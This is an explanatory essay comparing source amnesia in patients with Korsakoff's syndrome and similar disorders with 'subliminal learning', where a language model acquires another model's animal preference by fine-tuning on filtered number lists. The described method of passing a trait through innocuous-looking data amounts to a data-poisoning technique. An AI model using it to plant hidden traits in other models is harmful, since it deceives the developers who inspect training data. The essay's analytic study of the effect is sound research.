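# Trained preferences in language models compared with preferences of forgotten origin in amnesia

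## The comparison and the terms it needs

Amnesia is a loss of memory, usually after brain damage, but it doesn't always erase every effect of an experience. Some people with amnesia come to like or distrust someone but cannot recall what they were told about him. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can end up in a seemingly similar position. Further training gives a model a preference, and the model may be unable to identify the training data responsible.

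*Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985) describes patients with a severe memory disorder associated with alcoholism. They saw photographs of two men with invented biographies, one flattering and one damning. About twenty days later, most of them preferred the man with the flattering biography, though they could recall almost nothing of either biography. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model that had been instructed to love cats. The trained model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

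In both cases a preference is present, but its history is or may be missing. How much else the two cases have in common depends on exactly what is missing, and describing that requires terms from machine learning and the study of memory.

### What training leaves in a model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most of this computation is multiplying the input, coded as numbers, by large tables of numbers called weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 175 billion weights. Pre-training, a first and very long round of training on general text, sets their values. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights again.

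Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write fine-tuning as a move from the old weights $\Phi_0$ to new weights $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where the change $\Delta\Phi$ should make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target response $y$, and $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$. In the number-list case, $x$ is a request to continue a sequence and $y$ is more numbers, so training raises the probability of certain digits after certain other digits. No term in the sum involves an animal, so the preference for cats has to be a by-product of the weight changes that made those digits more probable.

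Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For one weight matrix $W_0$, the result is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The user picks the rank $r$, which is small, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. $A$ reduces the $k$ input numbers to $r$, and $B$ expands those $r$ numbers to $d$, so everything that fine-tuning adds at this point in the model depends on only $r$ numbers. With $d = k = 12{,}288$, the size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, a full matrix has about 151 million entries. At rank 8, the two small matrices have 196,608 entries in total, which is 768 times fewer. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the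 addition is zero until training begins. *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on the method, still describes it in essentially this way.

This procedure doesn't record which example caused which change. Each batch of examples adjusts the same weights, and the adjustments add up, much as a bank balance reflects every deposit without listing any. A model may still produce statements about where its preferences came from, because training text can contain such statements and the model can learn to repeat them. But any knowledge of those sources has to come from more than the fact that the weights changed.

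Training and use are separate operations. During training, an optimiser compares the model's probabilities with the wanted tokens and changes the weights to bring them closer. In ordinary use there are no wanted tokens. The model multiplies the input by its existing weights, produces a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Hu and colleagues suggest computing $W$ once, storing it, and then running the model as usual. A conversation therefore changes the model's input but not its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, it is usually because the software around it saved some text and put it back into the input. A company can also train its model on old conversations, but that is another round of fine-tuning.

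### What amnesia takes and what it spares

In 1957 Brenda Milner described the patient H.M., whose surgeons had removed part of the medial temporal lobe on both sides to relieve his epilepsy. *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) reports that H.M. forgot new experiences almost entirely, but kept his remote childhood memories and could hold a number in mind for a short time as well as other people his age. It later became clear that damage of this kind impairs only declarative memory, the kind that a person can bring to mind and state. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* gives the usual division of declarative memory into episodic memory, for events in one's own life, such as a week in Rome, and semantic memory, for facts, concepts and the meanings of words, such as the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy.

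Non-declarative memory is a looser category. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) lists habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming (handling something more easily after meeting it recently). All of these show in performance, and the person may not notice that they are using memory. In Squire's example, a large dog knocks down a child. She may keep both a declarative memory of the event and a lasting fear of dogs, and she will experience the fear as part of her personality rather than as a memory.

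Squire holds that people and animals acquire evaluative information, whether a thing is good or bad, largely as non-declarative memory. The research he cites is mostly on fear learning in rats, where a tone or a light precedes a shock. Forming an opinion of a man's character from his biography is quite different. The broader term "evaluative learning" covers both, and means coming to like or dislike something because of what accompanied it or what somebody said about it. The standard laboratory version is evaluative conditioning. *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* describes a typical case, in which people who repeatedly see a neutral face together with pleasant images come to judge the face more favourably.

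Psychologists disagree about how conscious this learning has to be. *Subliminal influence on preferences?* describes one family of theories in which preferences form only through conscious, deliberate reasoning, and another that adds an automatic route requiring no awareness of the pairing. Evidence from patients with amnesia doesn't directly settle the dispute, because the patients who looked at the two photographs may have consciously followed the biographies at the time and later forgotten them entirely.

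Source amnesia means remembering something one has learned without being able to recall where or when one learned it. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) begins with an observation that the psychologist Édouard Claparède made in 1911. He read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, the same disorder as in the photograph experiment, and a few minutes later she could give some of its details. But she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details were an idea that had passed through her mind by chance.

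Healthy people lose track of sources too, so Schacter and colleagues distinguished source *forgetting* from source *amnesia*. In their experiments, two people took turns telling participants made-up facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. A participant who later answers "fireman" but credits the wrong experimenter shows source forgetting. One who answers "fireman" but says he guessed, or saw it in a newspaper, shows source amnesia, because his account leaves out the whole learning episode. The definition depends on what a person can report, not on whether a record of the episode was lost or never formed, so it can also be used for a model, which may never have had such a record.

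This comparison is easy to confuse with one between H.M. and a model in use. Like H.M., such a model has old knowledge, can work with what is currently in front of it, and forms no lasting record of the conversation. But people with H.M.'s kind of damage still learn in non-declarative ways, whereas a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a conversation. In the comparison made here, fine-tuning, which changes the weights, corresponds to the patients' session with the photographs, and chatting with the finished model corresponds to the test twenty days later.

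### Three things to know about a preference

Someone who has a preference may have up to three kinds of knowledge about it. Disposition knowledge is being able to say correctly what one tends to prefer or do. Knowledge of the factual grounds is being able to state the facts that once supported the preference, for instance that the man in the photograph had cheated a friend. Source knowledge is being able to say which experience, or which training data, produced the preference.

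Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose the girl in Squire's example grows up and forgets the accident. She still has disposition knowledge, because she can say truthfully that dogs frighten her and predict that she will cross the road to avoid one. But she has only that kind, because she knows of no fact about dogs that would justify her fear and doesn't remember how it started.

*Like a rolling stone* (Moore and Turnbull, 2022) describes the sad case of a man called GA, who became profoundly amnesic at 19 when an operation to remove a cyst cut part of his fornix, a tract in the brain's memory circuit. His mother died soon after, and he has no memory of attending her funeral. In psychotherapy some years later, he could say that she was dead, yet he described waking up at home and being about to go and ask her whether he should put the kettle on. He knew the fact but did not remember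 the episode, and his everyday expectations had not changed to match the fact. His knowledge of her death also seems to have come and gone, since a report by his brain injury service, written just before the therapy began, recorded that he was unaware of it.

Source knowledge alone is easiest to arrange in a model. A developer could state in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that the model was last fine-tuned on number lists written by another model. The model could then repeat this correctly when asked, but the statement would not help it say which animal it now favours, or whether it favours any.

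The distinction separates the two opening cases. The patients once had grounds for their preference, the biographies, but forgot them along with the episode. The model trained on number lists never had any grounds, since its data contained nothing in favour of cats and the model that wrote the lists had only been told to love cats. If the trained model were asked why it likes cats and replied that they are graceful and independent, it would be giving reasons that played no part in its fine-tuning.

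Disposition knowledge is also harder to establish than it looks. Nief and colleagues measured the animal preference by giving the model 50 prompts, sampling 100 replies to each, and calculating how often the replies contained the target word. This measure treats the answer "cat" as the preference itself, so it can't show whether the model knows about the preference. Showing that would require a statement from the model about its preference, a separate set of choices, and agreement between the two. Similarly, a patient who points at one of two photographs may be showing only a preference, not knowledge of it.

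Source knowledge is hard to test because a correct answer can come from inference. A patient who notices that he distrusts a man may infer that somebody said bad things about the man. A model may say that its preferences come from its training data, which is true of every language model. An answer should count as source knowledge only if it identifies the particular experience or dataset that produced the preference, and neither of these does.

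### Recoverable by whom

Whether the origin of a preference is recoverable depends on who is trying to recover it. It is recoverable from within if the subject can state it when asked, using only what the subject has retained, and recoverable from outside if someone can establish it from the weights, the training data or other records, whatever the subject says.

Recovery from within depends a good deal on how one asks. Schacter and colleagues mention a 1928 report by MacCurdy, who told several Korsakoff patients his name and address. Given a set of alternatives minutes later, they picked the right answers but did not remember that he had told them. In models, Nief and colleagues found that the animal preference itself largely disappeared when the system prompt at testing differed from the one used in training. A model's reports about its training could be just as sensitive to wording, so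 a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that the model has nothing to report.

An outsider can easily trace the patients' preferences to their origin, but only because the experimenters wrote the biographies and kept them. Nobody can read a forgotten story out of a patient's brain. With a model, an outsider may have much more to work with. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the fine-tuned weights to get everything that fine-tuning added. With LoRA, they can also switch parts of that addition on and off. When Nief and colleagues switched it off at a single word of the system prompt, the model's name, little of the preference remained.

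This shows where in the computation the preference takes effect, but not what data produced it. Even the data may not be enough to explain the preference. The researchers had filtered the lists to leave only numbers and separators, so a person reading the file would find no mention of cats. The instruction given to the first model would readily explain the preference, if anyone had kept it.

Here, "preference" means a stable tendency to choose, favour or avoid something, whether or not feeling is involved, and a *trained* preference is one that training produced. There is every reason to think the patients' preferences involve feeling. Moore and Turnbull describe GA sobbing when the talk turned to his mother, and write that people with profound amnesia can both experience emotions and learn the emotional value of experiences. For a model, the evidence so far is a count of words in its replies.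 With this behavioural definition, the two can be compared without first deciding whether a model feels anything, and "the model likes cats" describes what the model tends to say and choose.

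## What patients with amnesia keep when they lose the source

*Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* reports two experiments by Johnson, Kim and Risse, the second of which is the photograph experiment. In the first, the same patients came to prefer melodies they had heard before (a mere-exposure effect), as did the control subjects, though the patients were worse at recognising the melodies. The photographs were a harder test because the patients had to form an opinion of a person. One man, the "good guy", had done noble things such as saving a life, while the other, the "bad guy", had done things such as abusing his wife. The control subjects matched the patients in age and education, and some were also alcoholic, which helps to separate the effects of amnesia from those of drinking.

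*The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) adds that the researchers tested the patients three times, between two hours and twenty days later, and asked which man they liked better and which was nicer. Between 78 and 89 per cent of the patients liked the good guy better. The figure was still 78 per cent after about twenty days, so most of the preference outlasted the patients' memory of the biographies.

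Those percentages could come from nine patients, since seven of nine is 78 per cent and eight of nine is 89, or from eighteen. If there were nine, at least seven would pick the good guy by chance about one time in eleven. The choice at twenty days is therefore not overwhelming evidence by itself, but the patients also rated the bad guy less favourably, which supports the same conclusion.

The patients' ratings were less extreme than the controls'. One explanation is that the controls still knew what the bad guy had done and judged him on that as well as on any lingering dislike. If so, the gap between the groups is roughly the effect of remembering the facts. Another explanation is that people with Korsakoff's syndrome may make unusual emotional judgements in general. Labudda, Todorovski and colleagues (2008), in *Judgment and memory performance for emotional stimuli*, found that such patients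 had difficulty with affective judgements because they misclassified neutral material. We can't tell from the photograph experiment which explanation is right.

Blessing, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients*, used a similar design with Alzheimer's patients and improved on it by having participants rate neutral male faces both before and after learning the invented biographies. A change in ratings therefore could not be explained by a face simply looking friendly. Both patients and healthy controls changed their ratings to fit the biographies. In the second session, the controls could recall the biographies and recognise the faces, but the patients could do neither. The patients' heart rates also varied with their emotion ratings, so the effect was not confined to what they said.

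### Boswell and the missing amygdala

Korsakoff's syndrome leaves much of the brain's memory circuitry in place. Plaisant, Shimamura and colleagues note that structural scans show damage in the midline diencephalon, a deep central region that includes the thalamus, although they also looked for problems in other regions. A patient with such damage might still form a memory of the biographies that is too weak to report but strong enough to influence a choice.

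Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, studied a man for whom this is much less plausible. The patient, whom they call Boswell, had damage to the entire medial temporal lobe on both sides and to connected areas at the front of the temporal lobes and in the middle of the frontal lobes. A caption in a Macmillan textbook attributes the damage to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. He had lost the hippocampus, which declarative memory depends on, and the amygdala, a small structure beside it that is important in learning fear. He was severely impaired at learning facts of every kind, including new faces.

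Over several days, one experimenter was consistently nice to Boswell, another was neutral and a third was curt. He could not recall having met any of them, but he preferred the nice experimenter to the neutral one and the neutral one to the curt one. This suggests that kindness raised his opinion and that curtness lowered it. A comparison of only the nice and curt experimenters could not have shown both effects.

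Tranel and Damasio conclude that this sort of learning requires neither the hippocampus nor the amygdala. They also argue that only a patient like Boswell can demonstrate it, because any facts that other patients still learn will contaminate the result. That is a fair concern, but it means their argument depends on one patient. If he had gone by looks alone, he would still have had a one in six chance of ranking the three people in this order.

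Todorov and Olson's result in *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces* seems to contradict his. They showed patients faces, each paired with a single sentence about good or bad behaviour, and later asked them to rate the faces for trustworthiness, likeability and competence and to choose between them. A patient with hippocampal damage learned about as well as healthy people. Two patients whose damage extended into the left amygdala and the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, learned little. All three still judged trustworthy-looking faces more favourably, so an inability to evaluate faces does not explain why two of them learned so little.

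Boswell's damage was, if anything, wider than theirs, so he can't have succeeded because more of his brain survived. A likelier reason is that he spent days with people who treated him well or badly, while Todorov and Olson's patients read a sentence about someone they would never meet. To dislike a man because of a sentence, one has to understand it and attach it to his face. The temporal pole may matter for this because it seems to contribute to social and emotional knowledge. The photograph experiment also used stories, and its success may have depended on areas that Korsakoff's syndrome spares and Boswell had lost. This explanation is a guess, but it fits all the patients. If it is right, amnesic people keep likes and dislikes formed through more than one kind of learning.

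### A mood is not a preference

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, asked whether a feeling can last after its cause is forgotten. Their patients had severe amnesia from damage confined to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Scientific American's *Happy or sad emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports five patients, while a summary by the medical journal NEJM reports four. The patients watched sad film clips one day, including the funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and funny clips on another.

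The researchers measured emotion half an hour before the clips, straight after them, and twice more over the next thirty minutes. They tested memory for the clips five to ten minutes after they ended, so they already knew how little the patients remembered when they took the last two emotion measurements. The patients stayed sadder than usual well after they had forgotten the facts of the films. Happiness lasted in a similar way in the second experiment, which any gloom from failing a memory test would not explain.

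A larger study, *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions*, points in the same direction. Twenty Korsakoff patients and twenty controls listened to four stories, one each for anger, fear, sadness and happiness, and marked their moods on paper scales. Half an hour later, the patients' memory of the stories was very poor, but the emotions they reported were no different from the controls'. How much people recalled was also unrelated to how strongly they felt, which suggests that the feelings did not depend on remembering parts of the story.

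None of this yet amounts to a preference. The patients were sad for a while, but they had not come to dislike anything in particular, and their sadness didn't need a film or a face to trigger it. *The memory fades the emotion remains*, in *Discover*, describes a follow-up with Alzheimer's patients. All four patients who could recall nothing of the films still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did after half an hour. The researchers suggest that a free-floating emotion, especially a negative one, sets off a search process. If the search is for an explanation, patients might settle on whatever is at hand and sincerely give the wrong reason for how they feel.

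### Keeping a fact and losing its origin

People with source amnesia remember a fact but not where they learned it. Schacter and colleagues had to make their memory task extremely easy to find any facts that survived. Of their eight patients, three had early Alzheimer's disease, and the others included people with an aneurysm, a head injury and encephalitis. Most could not recall more than one or two words from a list of twenty. So an experimenter asked a question with a made-up answer and supplied the answer, and one of the experimenters repeated the question after only one or four other questions. In a pilot test, four people without amnesia got more than 90 per cent right for both the answers and their sources.

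Nearly 40 per cent of the time when the patients answered correctly, they did not recollect that either experimenter had told them the answer. Because weak memories lose their details in everyone, Schacter and colleagues also tested people with normal memory, under conditions that lowered their recall of the answers to the patients' level. These people often forgot which experimenter had told them a fact, but they rarely forgot that one of the two had. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't account for the patients' errors.

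Schacter had earlier studied a young man with a head injury who learned little-known facts, such as that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later the man knew more than half of them, but he remembered where he had learned only 11% of the ones he knew. He usually said that he had guessed the answer or read it somewhere. A matched control subject remembered the source of every fact he got right.

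The patients with the photographs had lost more than the young man had. He could still state what the experimenter had told him, use it in an argument or look it up, but he did not know where he had learned it. The patients had also lost the factual grounds for their preferences. If someone told the young man that the experimenter had been making things up, he could at least work out which belief to drop. A Korsakoff patient who was told that the story about the wife was false would have no reason to connect this with the face he disliked, because he no longer remembers the story.

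Healthy people also commonly form an impression as information arrives and don't remember the details behind it, according to a review cited by Olson and colleagues. Olson and colleagues tested what happens to a judgement when people forget those details. College students read about men who had done something good or bad, and about men to whom something lucky or unlucky had happened, such as finding five dollars or being stuck in a lift for three hours. When 23 students rated the men immediately on a scale from 1 to 6, they slightly preferred the unlucky men (4.00) to the lucky ones (3.79). After a delay, both younger and older adults preferred the lucky men.

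Olson and colleagues argue that the reversal happens because people can't correct for luck they have forgotten. Good luck makes a person seem likeable by association. Someone who remembers that it was only luck, or who feels sorry for the man in the lift, can adjust for this, but someone who has forgotten the event can't. The immediate difference was small, and the comparison is between separate experiments. But if the explanation is right, forgetting can remove a person's reasons for a preference and also leave him with a different preference from the one he would have if he remembered the facts. The comparison of the good guy and the bad guy couldn't show this, because there the feeling agrees with the facts.

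### Damage in complementary places

Losing facts while keeping an emotional reaction doesn't by itself show that the brain has two systems, because facts may just be harder to remember, and damaged memory may lose the hardest things first. Finding someone with the opposite pattern would rule this out, and a 1995 conditioning experiment found such a person. It measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in anticipation of something unpleasant.

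One patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides learned which signals came before the unpleasant event but developed no bodily reaction to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides developed the reaction but did not learn which signals came before the event. A third, with damage to both structures on both sides, acquired neither. Because each ability survived without the other, a pattern called a double dissociation, neither can be just an easier version of the other. In people, the pattern also corresponds to known anatomy, which nobody can assume for a language model.

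The experiment measured a sweating response, which is different from an opinion of someone's character. The third patient failed to develop this response, yet Boswell, who had also lost both structures, formed preferences. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that conditioned bodily reactions need the amygdala, while the preferences Boswell formed over several days of company do not. If so, not all likes and dislikes depend on the amygdala, and the double dissociation covers only one part of evaluative learning.

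People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, still know facts but are no longer moved by them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, describes an experiment in which participants learned that a stranger had done something morally wrong. Patients with ventromedial damage hardly changed their opinion of the stranger's character, while patients with hippocampal damage changed theirs even more than healthy people did. This experiment is more comparable to the one with photographs than any measure of sweat is, because it concerns judgments of character. It also shows that poor declarative memory doesn't prevent a person from being affected by a story when they hear it.

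### Values that amnesic patients fail to learn

In *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019) found that seven amnesic patients could not learn which things brought rewards and which did not. Three had suffered a loss of oxygen to the brain, two a stroke and one encephalitis, and one had lost part of the left temporal lobe to surgery after prolonged seizures. Among the patients whose damage the researchers had information about, the hippocampus was the only area damaged in all of them. The finding suggests that values and facts are not cleanly separate, because if they were, people with hippocampal damage should still be able to learn what brings rewards.

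On each trial, participants saw a cartoon player in a patterned jumpsuit, predicted whether he would win money, and then saw whether he had. Three of the six players won 75 per cent of the time, and the other three won 25 per cent of the time. After two blocks of practice with feedback, the researchers compared accuracy in a third block. All seven patients scored at or below chance, but only three of the sixteen healthy controls did.

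Six patients came back for a version with four players, in case the original six players had been too many to keep track of. The patients again did worse than controls, though one scored 83 per cent. Palombo and colleagues write that six of seven patients were at or below chance in this version, but only six took part and one did well, so it must have been five of six. In a separate check, the patients could tell the jumpsuits apart.

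However, amnesic patients had succeeded at a very similar task in a 2013 study that Palombo and colleagues discuss. The patients learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, again from feedback that was right only most of the time, and did as well as healthy people when the feedback came immediately. Palombo and colleagues consider two differences between the tasks. Only the jumpsuit task involved money, so learning about value may itself rely on the hippocampus. The jumpsuits also had intricate patterns that shared colours and shapes, whereas the butterflies were in plain colours, and patients may have struggled with the jumpsuits because the hippocampus helps to keep similar things distinct. Palombo and colleagues lean towards thinking that both differences matter, because brain scans of healthy people also show hippocampal activity in value tasks with simple shapes.

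This result rules out the claim that amnesia spares everything to do with value, but it is limited evidence against the finding with the photographs. The reported scores measure how well patients predicted whether a player would win, not whether they had come to like the winners. The information also differed greatly. The bad guy's biography was damning throughout, while a "winning" player lost a quarter of the time, so participants had to build up an average over many trials about people who didn't particularly interest them. Amnesic patients may keep a strong impression from a consistent and vivid story and still fail to form a weak one from conflicting results.

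The same distinction may help with an unresolved argument over the gambling task, in which people draw cards from several decks and have to learn from uncertain wins and losses which decks to avoid. Patients with ventromedial damage keep making disadvantageous choices even when they know which decks are bad. Results for amnesic patients conflict. Moore and Turnbull hold that people with profound amnesia can base decisions on the emotional value they have learned, but other researchers have reported amnesic patients who never come to favour the good decks. Each deck mixes good and bad outcomes, much as Palombo's players do, so failure on the task would not show that a patient is unable to dislike somebody after an unpleasant meeting. Success would not prove that he learned without any memory of the cards either, since feedback continues throughout the task and he may remember the last few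 draws.

### Whether healthy people learn likes without awareness

The patients' results leave open whether people can acquire a liking from something they never consciously noticed. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* (Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai, 2014) describes this question as unsettled. A liking that seems automatic may simply reflect what a person knows, since someone who remembers that a symbol came with a reward has a good reason to choose it.

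Pine and colleagues tried to prevent participants from gaining that knowledge in the first place. They showed Japanese characters for a twentieth of a second, masked before and after by jumbles of other characters. Participants then had to decide by gut feeling whether to press a key. Pressing won a shekel (about 25 US cents) after some characters and lost one after others. On the third day, participants saw the characters plainly and chose the ones they preferred, tending to pick those that had come with gains over those that had come with losses.

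This happened even though on the second day every character had led to gains and losses equally often. The preference disappeared only in a group that the researchers had reminded of the original characters ten minutes before this second round of learning, again without letting them see the characters consciously. Pine and colleagues take this to mean that recalling an emotional association makes it open to change for a while, even when the person isn't aware of recalling it.

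The argument depends on the characters having been invisible. To check this, the researchers flashed pairs of other characters in the same way and asked whether the two were the same. They excluded two people who did significantly better than chance on this test or on a later recognition test, and two more who responded mechanically, which left 40 of 44. But a person who fails to beat chance over 60 trials may still see a little. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time, for example, would usually pass as unaware, and seeing a little might be enough to form a preference over the 160 learning trials. A sceptic can therefore accept that people formed the preferences but deny that they did so without awareness.

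The patient studies raise a similar but milder doubt, since a patient who fails to recall a story may still retain some of it. Blessing and colleagues included a recognition test, which is a stricter check. That is a good reason to give their study more weight, even though it isn't especially well known.

### Four marks of a preference that has outlived its grounds

Describing the patients' preferences in terms that don't presuppose a brain makes them easier to compare with those of trained models. Four features are enough for this description, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

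The first is that a person still judges something to be good or bad after losing the information behind that judgment. We must show that the information is missing now and also have reason to think that the person once had it. Without that reason, the case is closer to the masked characters than to the photographs.

The preference also appears when its object is shown again. Patients think less of the bad guy when they see his face, but they don't go about in a bad mood because of him. Blessing's patients showed such preferences without recognising the faces at all. A sadness that follows a film and wears off is not a preference of this kind. A woman is said to have refused Claparède's hand the day after he pricked her with a hidden pin, without being able to say why, which fits the same pattern but is only an anecdote.

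The third mark is that the patient can state the preference but not its basis. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because choosing a photograph doesn't by itself show that the patient knows his own disposition. The ratings help because they agree with the choices, but patients also made them while looking at the photographs. A stronger test would compare patients' choices with predictions they made before seeing the faces again. That might be impossible for patients who don't remember the faces, since they may only know what they like while they are looking at it.

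The last mark is that injury can remove either the memory for details or the learned response and leave the other, which supports the view that people store the two in separate systems. The other three marks could hold without separate systems. A single system might lose details faster than it loses an overall evaluation, and a person with such a system would behave just like the patients with the photographs. The evidence for separate damage is clear for conditioned bodily reactions. It is much less consistent for opinions about people, because the results from Boswell and from Todorov and Olson's patients suggest different roles for the amygdala.

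## Experiments that pass a preference through unrelated data

The experiment with number lists follows a procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint and published in *Nature* in 2026. In the effect they called subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on data that the teacher wrote and that have no evident connection to the trait. These data therefore seem a good place to look for a counterpart to the patients' forgotten biographies.

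Nief and colleagues closely follow the original procedure. They give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. Then they show it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list. They filter the replies, keep 10,000 of them, and fine-tune the student on these. The student is the same model as the teacher, but it never sees the instruction about cats. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. Some students do more than name the animal, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

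Numbers can have meanings too, so a list might hint at cats without using the word. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used a second language model to remove any list that seemed to do so. The filter's instructions mention the number 9, because cats are said to have nine lives, and the sequence 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. Training on the remaining lists still passed on the preference, raising the share of answers naming the cat from 2.0 per cent to an average of 67.7 per cent.

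That student and its teacher were both Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When Blank and colleagues gave the same lists to four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of cat answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Lists also failed to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and an unrelated model called OLMo. If the numbers contained a code for cats that any model could learn, these students should have learned it too. The lists seem to pass on a preference only to a model that shares the teacher's starting weights.

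Cloud and colleagues also passed traits through code and written-out reasoning. They found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Some calculus shows why shared starting weights might matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, and suppose that training has moved the teacher a short way from them, to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Let $f(\theta)$ be everything the model outputs on the training prompts, written as one long list of numbers. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. For small $\varepsilon$,

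$$f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon d) \approx f(\theta_0) + \varepsilon J d$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs,

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon d)\rVert^2$$

At the starting point, the gradient of this error is approximately $-\varepsilon J^\top J d$. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by a step of size $\eta$, so the student's first step is

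$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with $d$:

$$d^\top \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so to this order of approximation the student can't move away from its teacher. It moves closer unless $Jd$ is zero, which would mean the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. The argument holds whatever the prompts are about.

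The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the student began at other weights $\theta_1$, its error would include the difference between $f(\theta_1)$ and $f(\theta_0)$, which is unrelated to the teacher's trait and probably much larger than $\varepsilon J d$. Correcting that error could move the student in either direction along $d$.

A student can, however, move towards its teacher without acquiring the teacher's trait. For example, a tiny model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, with an output of $a + b$ on number prompts and a liking for cats of $b - 2a$. Training raised the teacher's $b$ by $\varepsilon$, so its number output and its liking for cats both rose by $\varepsilon$. A student that copies the number output raises both weights by $\eta\varepsilon$. It has moved towards its teacher, because $b$ has risen, but its liking for cats has fallen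 by $\eta\varepsilon$. Whether a trait appears depends on whether the weights that affect the training outputs also affect the trait in the same direction.

The result also covers only one small step with one kind of error, whereas real students take many steps on tokens the teacher sampled. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, and treats learning from them as recovering a signal from noisy measurements. Even without noise, the first step is $J^\top J d$ rather than $d$, so it exaggerates the parts of $d$ that affect the outputs most. In the paper's single-step experiments, correcting for this unequal sensitivity with Fisher whitening substantially improved the direction the student recovered.

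A more serious limitation is that the derivation doesn't cover a teacher that only has a prompt. Such a teacher's weights are exactly $\theta_0$, so $d$ is zero, and its numbers differ from the untrained model's only because its input contains an extra paragraph about cats. Most experiments with language models use prompted teachers. Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect with fine-tuned teachers, and Blank and colleagues repeated this by training a teacher on 400 questions and answers in which it favoured cats. After nine passes through this teacher's number lists, the student named cats 19.2 per cent of the time, much less often than students trained on the prompted teacher's lists. At least in this comparison, the effect was therefore weaker with the kind of teacher that the derivation covers.

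A simpler network fits the derivation better. Cloud and colleagues trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, with one output for each digit and three extra outputs. A student trained only to copy the three extra outputs recognised more than half of the digits, compared with one in ten by guessing. Blank and colleagues report that in such networks the effect appears after a single step of plain gradient descent.

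Blank and colleagues report that, in language models, plain gradient descent fails to pass the preference to the student, and that training needs an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They attribute this to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which otherwise drown out the weak signal from the teacher. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as their usual optimiser. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same settings, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

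### What the numbers carry

Zur and colleagues proposed that particular numbers and animals are entangled in the model's vocabulary. A model computes the probabilities of many tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't adjust each probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would come to favour owls. The link also appears without training, since telling a model in its prompt that it loves 087 can make it name the owl.

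Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested this link with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. If the proposal is right, numbers whose stored output vectors resemble an animal's should be the ones that make the model name that animal. The correlation averaged 0.188 in the model with 8 billion weights and 0.108 in the one with 70 billion. In two small Qwen models, which split a number such as 087 into separate digits, the corresponding association was slightly negative. One way of averaging over the digits produced a positive association, but Velmurugan traced it to differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

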